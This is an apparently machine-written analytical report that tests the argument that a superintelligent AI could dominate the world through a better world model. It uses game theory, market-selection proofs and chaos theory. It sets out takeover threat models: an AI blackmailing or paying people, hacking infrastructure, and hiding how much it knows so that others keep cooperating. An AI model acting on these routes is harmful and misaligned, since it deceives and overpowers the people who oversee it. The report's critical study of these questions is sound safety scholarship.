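# Can a more capable agent dominate through a better model of the world, and do current AI systems produce new understanding?

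## The argument and the terms it depends on

Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a machine that understood the world much better than people do could take and keep control of it. This dominance argument is only about ability. Whether such a machine would want control is a separate question with its own literature. The machine they describe is usually a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as, roughly, a system that greatly exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking.

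The machine would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to take lasting control of the world against all opposition. How large a lead it needs depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a ruler also has to survive everyone else's attacks.

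People disagree about whether present systems produce new understanding or only rearrange what humans had already worked out, and this dispute matters to the argument. "Present systems" here means the AI models in use in late 2026, mostly large language models and the agents that run on them.

The argument has five premises:

1. An agent can have a much better world model than its rivals. A world model is whatever an agent holds that lets it predict what will happen next, including what will follow from its own actions.
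2. A better world model yields better plans.
3. Rivals cannot copy or offset the advantage in time.
4. The agent can act on its plans.
5. The gains compound into a decisive strategic advantage.

The list is a reconstruction from several authors, who stressed different steps. The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance.

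### Where the premises come from

Compounding is the oldest part of the argument. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was in favour of this, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition, quoted by Bostrom, that the machine must be docile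 enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's reasoning implies that each redesign would improve the machine, but not by how much. If each redesign brought half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the dominance argument, later treated the size of these gains as the central unknown. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power a system gets from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

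*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky for MIRI, is about how thinking leads to power. Five million years ago, the ancestors of lions had claws and muscle, while the ancestors of humans had no armour, venom or tools. Yet humans went on to smelt steel, manipulate DNA and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that it took intelligence to invent guns, and money too.

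Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks this misreads the history. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to discoveries that people shared and accumulated over generations. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Her objection seems right, though limited. The human triumph over other animals is only weak evidence about what one clever individual could do, because it reflects the power of whole societies with libraries and trade.

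This objection is weaker if the agent is itself the size of a society. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that an AI can copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, and that the copies can share a goal, think faster than people and work without breaks. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. It is therefore best to picture the "agent" in the five premises as a large organisation of copies.

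*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, published on the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about some outcome. Anyone can score predictions against events, so one world model can be objectively better than another. But Yudkowsky and Soares also infer that minds with the same starting information tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve, which complicates the idea that a more capable agent could dominate through a better world model. A lasting gap requires rivals who either stay much worse at using evidence or lack evidence that the agent has.

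Yudkowsky has argued that one agent could learn far more than another from the same evidence. In a parable about a civilisation of geniuses, he wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. His reasoning relies on the way the effects of successive observations multiply. An agent that rules out half of its remaining hypotheses with each observation gets from a billion to one in 30 observations, while an agent that rules out a quarter each time needs about 72. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, judges the claim wrong or at least misleading. Newton's and Einstein's theories put the apple in the same pixels in all three frames, so the frames alone give no reason to prefer either. The dominance argument requires only a model good enough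 to out-plan the opposition, so it could hold even if Yudkowsky's stronger claim is false.

The premise that rivals cannot catch up comes mostly from Bostrom. He grants that imitation normally favours those behind, but compares them to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the riders in front if they drop too far back. A rival that is far behind may lack the understanding or equipment to use the leader's discoveries, and a strong enough leader may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI would also keep secrets better than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

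Bostrom's worked example shows how a modest lead could be enough. Suppose a project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If a second project reaches human level six months after the first, it will still be three months short of the crossover when the first finishes. The example depends on progress accelerating late in the year. If capability rose evenly, the second project would be halfway to strong superintelligence by then.

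Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined this dependence in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability, especially a surprising one, could bring a decisive advantage. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional. He argued that a billion-dollar project that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and he thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. Grace adds an economic reason for doubt, which is that she expects AI systems' intellectual work to be sold, as most human work is, and so to add to the knowledge everyone shares.

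Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI could act on its plans. It could pay, persuade or blackmail people into doing things for it, then break into the computers that run infrastructure, and eventually control its own machinery. They cite a language model that asked its audience on X for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, according to AI Frontiers. But they also include steering in their definition of intelligence, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this assumes their conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without being able to clear the traffic.

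Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that good prediction itself takes steering, because someone who wants a theory of physics has to plan experiments and fetch stronger magnets when the first ones fail. This shows that a strong predictor must be able to choose actions, but not that it will have the money, machines, legal rights or trust it would need to prevail over people who resist. People can withhold all of these, so the fourth premise needs separate evidence.

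### What counts as a world model

AI researchers use "world model" to mean several different things, as Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Engineers who work on control and robotics often mean a function that takes the present state of an environment and an action, and returns a probability for each possible next state, written p(next state | present state, action). A robot can use this function to predict the results of a movement before making it. Researchers who look inside neural networks tend to mean an internal representation, which is a pattern of activity that tracks some feature of the world, such as where the pieces stand on a board, whether or not anybody designed the network to track it. Developers of video generators and physics simulators mean a system that produces the scene itself, which people can watch or use to train other agents.

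A system can have one of these without the others. A video generator may render a shattering glass convincingly but be unable to work out what would have happened if somebody had caught it. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Planning requires the second kind, because planning means comparing what would follow from different actions. The definition in the first premise covers any of the three, so long as it supports such comparisons. The model also need not be a separate component. A theorem in the next section concerns agents that must contain a model because they reach many different goals.

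### Explanation, prediction and novelty

Harbour authorities can compile a tide table by measuring the water for years and extending the patterns they find. A good table gives the time and height of high water a year ahead, and sailors can rely on it without knowing what causes tides. The theory of gravity explains why tides happen. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, which stretches the oceans into two bulges, and the Earth's rotation carries most coasts through both each day. We can also use the theory to work out things that no table contains. For example, if the Moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be an eighth as strong, because that force falls with the cube of the distance.

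The theory is an explanation, meaning an account of why something happens that can also be used to answer questions it was not built for. Explanations of this kind are central to the physicist David Deutsch's account of knowledge. The table will still predict next Tuesday's tide in one harbour better than the theory alone, which leaves out the shape of the coast and the seabed. So a theory that explains more does not always predict better. An explanation has the advantage where there are no records to rely on, as would be the case in an attempt to take over the world.

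Novelty has levels: a discovery can be a new result, a new method for reaching answers, or a new concept for posing questions. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. This was a new result, which he reached with the mechanics of his day. Willard Libby's radiocarbon dating, developed in the 1940s, was a new method. It let archaeologists estimate the age of plant and animal remains from the carbon-14 left in them. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets in the 1870s introduced a new concept, which gave mathematicians their first precise way to ask whether one infinity is larger than another.

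In this report, new understanding means an explanation, method or concept that nobody had before. The discovery of Neptune does not qualify on its own, because a planet is none of these. Recombination means joining existing ideas that were previously separate. It can produce substantial new understanding, as when Libby developed radiocarbon dating by applying known nuclear physics to a known problem in archaeology. Whether an idea has old parts is therefore a separate question from whether it gives people new understanding.

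### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers run text from the internet through it, and at each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An automatic procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised this score, and repeats this billions of times.

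The If Anyone Builds It website explains why training scores a network on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the score were the probability itself, then for an event that happens 80 per cent of the time, a network that always gave 100 per cent would average 0.8, while one that gave 80 per cent would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so training would teach overconfidence. With the logarithm, a network gets the best average score by giving exactly 80 per cent.

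Zhu observes that the text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and predicting it well can require some grasp of them, even though nobody designed this objective to teach a network how the world behaves. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want and train it by reward. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or a person grades the attempts, and the training makes highly graded responses more likely. Text prediction rewards matching what people wrote, but training by reward can favour something new, since a correct proof earns a high grade whether or not anyone has written it down before.

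### Why new understanding bears on catching up

An agent can gain a lasting lead from knowledge that only it has, but not from published knowledge, which its rivals can read too. From the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They kept the ideas secret, so academics could not learn them by reading and caught up only by discovering them independently, in 1976 and 1978. China's monopoly on silk lasted more than two thousand years and, according to Bostrom, ended when a Japanese expedition carried off silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft.

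Rivals can thus rediscover or steal private knowledge, so having it does not by itself establish the third premise. How long the advantage lasts probably depends on the level of the knowledge. A rival with the same methods can ask the same question and get the same hidden result. A hidden concept is harder to match, because the rival does not know there is a question to ask.

An agent might also gain an advantage from published knowledge alone, by combining it faster or better than anyone else. Its rivals would already have the same material but would need a comparable system to catch up. If current AI systems can only recombine published knowledge, their owners could gain no more than this advantage over competitors with access to the same publications. But if the systems produce new understanding, a company that kept its strongest model and the model's findings private could have knowledge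 that its competitors would have to discover or steal.

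## What mathematics says a better model is worth

Under simplifying assumptions, mathematicians and economists have worked out what better knowledge is worth, and in some situations it is worth less than nothing.

### Agents that succeed at many goals contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot succeed at a wide range of long tasks unless it has learned how its environment behaves. Some AI researchers had hoped to build capable agents without a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that an agent could get by on sensing and reacting, because the world is its own best model.

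Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action moves it from one state to another with a fixed probability, P. The world model, in the control engineer's sense, is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Since even a perfect agent may fail by chance, each agent is compared with the best possible one. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible for that goal. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

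Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch its choices can then calculate each P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a lamp lights with probability P whenever a robot pulls a lever. An experimenter tells the robot that it can start by turning left, in which case the lamp must light at most 10 times in 25 pulls, or by turning right, in which case it must light more than 10 times. The robot has to choose before it sees any results, so its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The experimenter then repeats the question with 11 in place of 10, then 12, and so on. If P is 0.6, a perfect robot turns right until the number reaches 15 and left from then on, and 15 out of 25 gives 0.6. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely option only when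 it is at least nine-tenths as likely as the other, so it cannot switch far from 15.

Each pull adds two sub-goals (getting to the lever and seeing the result) and the opening turn adds one, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at depth 51 and √(0.5/450), or about 0.033, at depth 501. Even an unreliable agent needs a fairly accurate model if its goals are long. With a failure rate of δ = 0.9, the bound at depth 501 is 0.1.

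The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the lamp lights only 1 per cent of the time, the error at depth 51 could be 0.021, about twice the true probability. An agent could therefore be competent at most things and still treat some rare events as impossible. This matters because an attempt to take over the world would probably depend on rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

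Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent with only immediate goals, which it must reach with its next action, can be perfect at them without its choices revealing anything about the size of any P. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not whether that action works 30 or 90 per cent of the time.

The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act at random, the result holds only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about its environment.

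Limiting what the agent can see matters little to the proof. A blindfolded robot wandering at random would eventually return to the lever again and again, so it would need knowledge only for its first turn. But this depends on the robot having unlimited time and on the goals being about the real state of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

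These theorems show that competence requires a model, but not that a model brings power, because they measure success against the best that any agent could do with the same available actions. If the best possible agent had a one in a million chance of taking over a town, an agent with a 0.9 in a million chance would meet the standard for δ = 0.1.

The assumptions also leave out much of what the dominance argument is about. In the environments that Richens and colleagues study, an agent can get from any state to any other, so no loss is permanent. The probabilities of moving between states also never change, so these environments can include rivals who adapt only if each state includes everything those rivals have learned.

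The proof implies that keeping an agent's weights secret may not keep its knowledge private, because the experimenter needs only the agent's choices. A rival who could set goals for the agent could in principle extract its model of the environment in the same way, although the goals in the proof are too long and artificial to make this easy. A company that sells access to its best system runs this risk, which it could avoid by keeping the system to itself.

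### When accurate traders take everyone's wealth

In one economic model, better knowledge leads to something like total dominance. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with accurate beliefs win money from traders with inaccurate ones until only the accurate traders are left. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) reviews the main proofs. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that only traders with correct beliefs survive if all traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible event. Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended this in 2006 to any economy in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

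In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give a simple example in which each round ends in state A or state B, and traders can buy securities that pay out only in A or only in B. The traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each trader therefore saves a fixed fraction of her wealth each round and divides it between the securities in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to A and B.

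Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6. One trader believes this, and the other believes that the chance is 0.5. When A happens, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's goes up by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, since she put more of her savings on A. When B happens, it changes by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201

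per round. Over 100 rounds this adds up to 2.01, which corresponds to a ratio of about 7.5 to 1 if the two began with equal wealth. Luck still matters at this point. If A happens 55 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 18 per cent, the accurate trader will be behind. After 1,000 rounds the typical ratio is more than 500 million to one, and the chance that she is behind is less than one in a thousand.

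Her advantage shrinks quickly as her rival's estimate improves. If he believed the chance was 0.59 rather than 0.5, she would need about 9,700 rounds to reach the ratio she otherwise reaches in 100. Reducing his error to a tenth would reduce the growth rate of her lead to about a hundredth.

A rival who learns can also limit his losses, so a better world model brings runaway gains only against rivals who keep making the same mistake. Suppose he starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the chance of A, and updates by Bayes' rule after each round. In a typical run, he will be behind by about 8 to 1 after 100 rounds but by only 26 to 1 after 1,000. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that survival among traders who learn this way depends on how many unknown quantities they have to estimate. The accurate trader in the example has none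 to estimate, so she still wins in the end, but slowly.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. A trader's discount factor is the weight she puts on consumption in the next round relative to this one, and in this example it equals the fraction of her wealth that she saves. Suppose the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and the mistaken one has 0.99. His extra saving moves the logarithm of the wealth ratio in his favour by ln(0.99/0.96) = 0.0308 per round, more than the 0.0201 that she gains from accuracy. After 100 rounds he will typically be ahead by about 2.9 to 1. In the long run he will own nearly everything, and the market price will reflect his false belief that A has a chance of 0.5.

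Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy, a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. Relative entropy is zero for the accurate trader and 0.0201 for the mistaken one, which makes the accurate trader's index about −0.041 and the mistaken trader's about −0.030. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything, so in this case the accurate trader does.

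The result can also fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot bet on everything they disagree about. Suppose three outcomes are possible, but the only securities for sale are one that pays in the first outcome and one that pays in the second or third. Two traders who agree about the first outcome will buy the same securities, even if one is badly wrong about the other two. If neither has other income that depends on the outcome, the mistake costs nothing. Coury and Sciubba proved that a trader with false beliefs can survive in incomplete markets, even if she is less patient than a rival who knows the truth. Her false beliefs also affect prices. According to Beker and Chattopadhyay, the trader with correct beliefs may even be the one who loses everything in such a market.

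Real markets are incomplete, which matters to the dominance argument. Nobody sells securities that cover every possible political crisis, scientific discovery or change in the law, so an agent that foresaw such events could not always profit from them. Whether AI forecasters profit in existing markets is an empirical question.

The theorem also assumes that the losers keep betting. The mistaken trader in the example does so without ever asking why he keeps losing to the same person. People who faced an opponent with a long winning record might well ask why they were losing, and stop betting.

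### When knowing more helps and when it hurts

Suppose one doctor sees a patient's test results, while another sees copies with random errors. The first doctor can do at least as well as the second on any decision, since she could always add the same kind of errors to her results. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 that the reverse also holds. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then the second is equivalent to the first with noise added.

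Extra information never has negative value for a lone decision-maker, because she can ignore it. But Blackwell's standard for one source being better than another is so demanding that in many pairs neither source meets it. A general who knows only the size of the enemy's army will make some decisions better, and others worse, than one who knows only its position.

Extra information also cannot hurt the player who receives it in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved this for a broad class of such games in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020), and De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*. In these games, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average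 result, whatever the opponent does. A player who gets new information can still use that strategy and may also have better ones.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel also describe a theorem by Marcin Pęski about which changes in information help a player in every zero-sum game. When the players' signals are independent, the only such changes are those that improve her own information, worsen her opponent's, or do both. So a player who cannot learn more can still gain by jamming, hiding or lying. The gain may be zero, because a player in a hopeless position may lose even if she knows everything.

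Outside two-player zero-sum games, extra information can do harm. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). Somebody draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses the colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each receives $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the one who is right receives $6 and the other nothing.

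If neither player has seen the card, the second player's best choice is the colour the first didn't name, and each receives $3 on average. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and receive $2 each.

The first player is also worse off if she alone sees the card and the second player knows she has seen it. If he named the opposite colour to hers, she would name the true colour and take the $6. So he copies her, and each receives $2. She cannot get back to $3 by promising to ignore what she saw, because he has no reason to believe her. But if she looks in secret, he will name the opposite colour as before, and she will receive $6 every time.

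| Who has seen the card | First player's average payoff | Second player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | $3 | $3 |
| Both players | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, and the second knows it | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, and the second does not know it | $6 | $0 |

The first player gains $3 from the knowledge if nobody else knows she has it, and loses $1 if they do. This fits the argument in *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) that examples of harmful information compare two different games. The paper shows that when both cases are part of one larger game, a player who alone receives better information cannot end up worse off. The harm comes from how the other players respond to knowing that she is informed.

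The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in 1971. Imagine two farmers who know that a storm will destroy one of their crops, but not whose. They can agree in advance to share whatever survives. If one farmer is known to have seen a perfect forecast, the other will refuse, because the first would sign only if his own crop were going to fail. People would be similarly wary of any bet, contract or treaty that an AI system with a reputation for extraordinary foresight was eager to enter.

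Rivals can also exploit an agent that watches them closely. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which two manufacturers choose how much of the same product to make. Suppose, for illustration, that production is free and the price is $120 minus the total number of units they make. If they choose at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600. If one of them can see the other's choice before making her own, he will make 60 units, because he knows that her best response is to make only 30. He then earns $1,800 and she earns $900. She would earn more if she could not see his choice, because he could not then count on her to make less. People facing an agent that predicts them well might similarly commit themselves first and leave it to adjust.

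*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies games in which one player has better information than the other about economic conditions. It finds that the better-informed player can end up with the lower payoff, because he may be more uncertain about his rival's behaviour. The world model in the dominance argument has to include other people's behaviour, so an agent that excelled only at physics or engineering might not have the relevant advantage.

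However, an agent can profit from information without playing the game. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) analysed an outsider who knows something that matters to the players and can choose what to tell them. In the card game, an outsider who had seen the card could lower both players' payoffs from $3 to $2 by announcing its colour, so each player should be willing to pay up to $1 to keep the outsider silent. An AI system that advised many competing companies or governments would have some of this power, as long as they believed it.

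How far these results apply to an attempted takeover depends on which kind of game it resembles. A fight to the finish between two sides is close to zero-sum, so better information cannot hurt the side that has it. With three or more parties, that is no longer guaranteed, even if the game is zero-sum. The card game becomes zero-sum if the bank that pays the winnings counts as a third player, but seeing the card can still cost the first player money. An AI system seeking control would face many governments, companies and individuals. It would need some of them to cooperate, at least at first, so it would have good reason to hide how much it knew.

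### Force, changes in the rules and the cost of acting

None of these models allows one party to seize what another owns. In the market model, the accurate trader keeps everything she wins, and the mistaken trader pays his losses without resisting, down to his last dollar. The model doesn't cover Christiano's suggestion that people would confiscate a dominant firm's assets, or the scenario in which an AI breaks into the computers that run infrastructure. Once force is possible, weapons, numbers and position matter as well as knowledge.

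The players in these models also follow the same rules to the end, whereas people who are losing often try to change them. An exchange can suspend trading, and a government can ban a product or tax a fortune. In the example with equally patient traders whose beliefs are 0.6 and 0.5, a tax of only 2 per cent of the accurate trader's wealth in each round would cancel her advantage. An agent with political influence could also change the rules in its own favour, and the theorems do not show which side would succeed.

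These models also omit the resources needed to gain knowledge and act on it. The accurate trader pays nothing for her beliefs or her trades, and Richens and colleagues count only whether an agent reaches its goal, not how much time, energy or money it uses. If gathering information cost the accurate trader 2 per cent of her wealth each round, it would cancel her advantage, as the levy does. A fixed cost would take a smaller share of her wealth as she grew richer, so it would matter most at the start, when an agent seeking control would have little money and few people willing to act for it.

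## Limits on prediction, and whether they limit control

In the market model, the accurate trader has her knowledge from the start. A real agent has to acquire it, which is not always possible. Some systems magnify small errors so quickly that nobody can forecast them far ahead. Some facts are available only to people who run an experiment or have access to private records.

### How far ahead anyone can predict a pinball

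A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out what this means for an idealized pinball table. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

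Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on. If the player's estimate of b is wrong by a small amount db, her estimate of θ will be wrong by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the ball's real path will diverge from the predicted one by an angle of 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths will be at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

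new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, it reaches at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of one could miss it.

Better instruments help surprisingly little. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely adds only about 4.3 bounces to the forecast (ln 1000 / ln 5). A player who knew the position to within 10⁻⁴ m, a tenth of a millimetre, could predict about 3 bounces before the error reached 2 cm. With a precision of 10⁻⁷ m she could predict between 7 and 8, and with atomic precision about 12.

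Heninger thinks no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain. This limit seems too low. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would raise the limit to about 22 bounces. But the principle still limits how far any intelligence could predict, since predicting 100 bounces would require an initial error of less than 10⁻⁷¹ m.

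The weather is also chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days, beyond which averages from past years do better than simulations. Forecasters have approached this limit slowly. According to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980.

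*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that even unlimited thinking power would not bring unlimited skill, because performance on some tasks has a low limit. AI Impacts compares three games. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. In chess, computers have played far better than people for decades. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, however clever they are.

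This rules out some of the stranger stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in her next conversation. That change sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in command of deadly nanofactories. Such a chain would include a chaotic process that no intelligence could predict.

The limit may also apply to people's thoughts. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that when they do, errors in predicting them typically multiply in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain might soon behave differently from the original. An AI could then test thousands of messages on a simulated copy of a person, send the one that worked, and still fail to manipulate them. It might still learn that one message persuades 30 people in 100 and another only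 3. Swindlers already make a living from knowing what people tend to fall for, without simulating their brains. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) also rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general, since some of it is easy to foresee long in advance.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

An agent that can choose between a safe route and a chaotic one does not need a model of the chaotic one. In Heninger's account of expert pinball, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They avoid the part of the table where the ball is unpredictable, so their scores don't depend on forecasting 12 bounces. Heninger argues that an agent cannot plan to do consistently well if it cannot predict what will happen, but his own example shows that this doesn't follow.

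Fast feedback can also replace long forecasts. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after each bounce, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. If the ball were going straight back and forth between two disks, the error would grow to a little over half a millimetre before each nudge brought it back to a tenth, so she could keep the ball there indefinitely. With the same camera but no nudges, she would lose track of the ball after about three bounces.

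Engineers rely on this kind of control. In experimental fusion reactors, control systems adjust the magnets thousands of times a second to hold a plasma that would otherwise escape almost immediately. A robot at the University of Tokyo wins every game of rock-paper-scissors without understanding its opponent's mind. Its camera detects which shape the person's hand is forming, and its own hand responds within milliseconds. Chaos can make a system take less effort to control, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later.

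An agent may also be able to avoid a difficult prediction by changing the situation. Somebody who wanted only a high pinball score could pay a professional to play, steer the ball with a magnet, reprogram the machine, or fake a photograph of the display. A government cannot forecast individual hurricanes years ahead, but it can stop subsidizing insurance on exposed coasts so that fewer people live there.

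AI Impacts concedes that people can sometimes remove chaos from a system or choose which of several chaotic patterns it follows, and that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic. It also suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to make its surroundings less chaotic, because predictable things are easier to plan with. Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore limits only agents that act once and then wait. The AI in the box could not bring about a distant event with a single remark, but it might do so if it could keep observing and intervening.

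Controlling a chaotic system, however, requires continuous access to sensors, machinery or people. AI Impacts points out that anyone who wanted to steer the weather would have to adjust their actions daily, because the errors never stop growing. An agent that lost contact with such a system would soon lose its influence over it. Proponents of the dominance argument therefore have to show separately that an agent could get and keep this access.

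Opponents can also make control harder by reacting faster than the agent, hiding their actions from it, or acting at random. If the rock-paper-scissors players had to seal their choices in envelopes, and the person chose by rolling a die, the robot would win only a third of the games on average.

Another problem with using chaos as a general argument against superintelligence is that it would count against humans too. People live among chaotic weather, ecosystems and markets, yet they build cities and fly across oceans by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to plan around. To show that a superintelligence could not do much better, one would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities. Nobody has shown this, and the progress of science suggests otherwise.

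### When short forecasts are enough

An agent that cannot influence its surroundings can still adapt to them, which also reduces its need for long forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, study a decision-maker who has to set some quantity X in each period, such as a factory's output or the rate of a tax. Her losses in each period are

½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²,

where θ is the best value for that period's conditions and α measures how costly it is to change course. Because the change is squared, moving 10 units at once costs ten times as much as moving one unit in each of 10 periods. This ought to make early warnings valuable.

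In every period she receives new forecasts of θ for all later periods. Millner and Heyen calculate how she should divide a fixed amount of accuracy among forecasts of different lengths. In their main examples, she should spend most of it on forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little on anything beyond ten, even if changing course is expensive, because she will get better forecasts of distant periods as they get closer.

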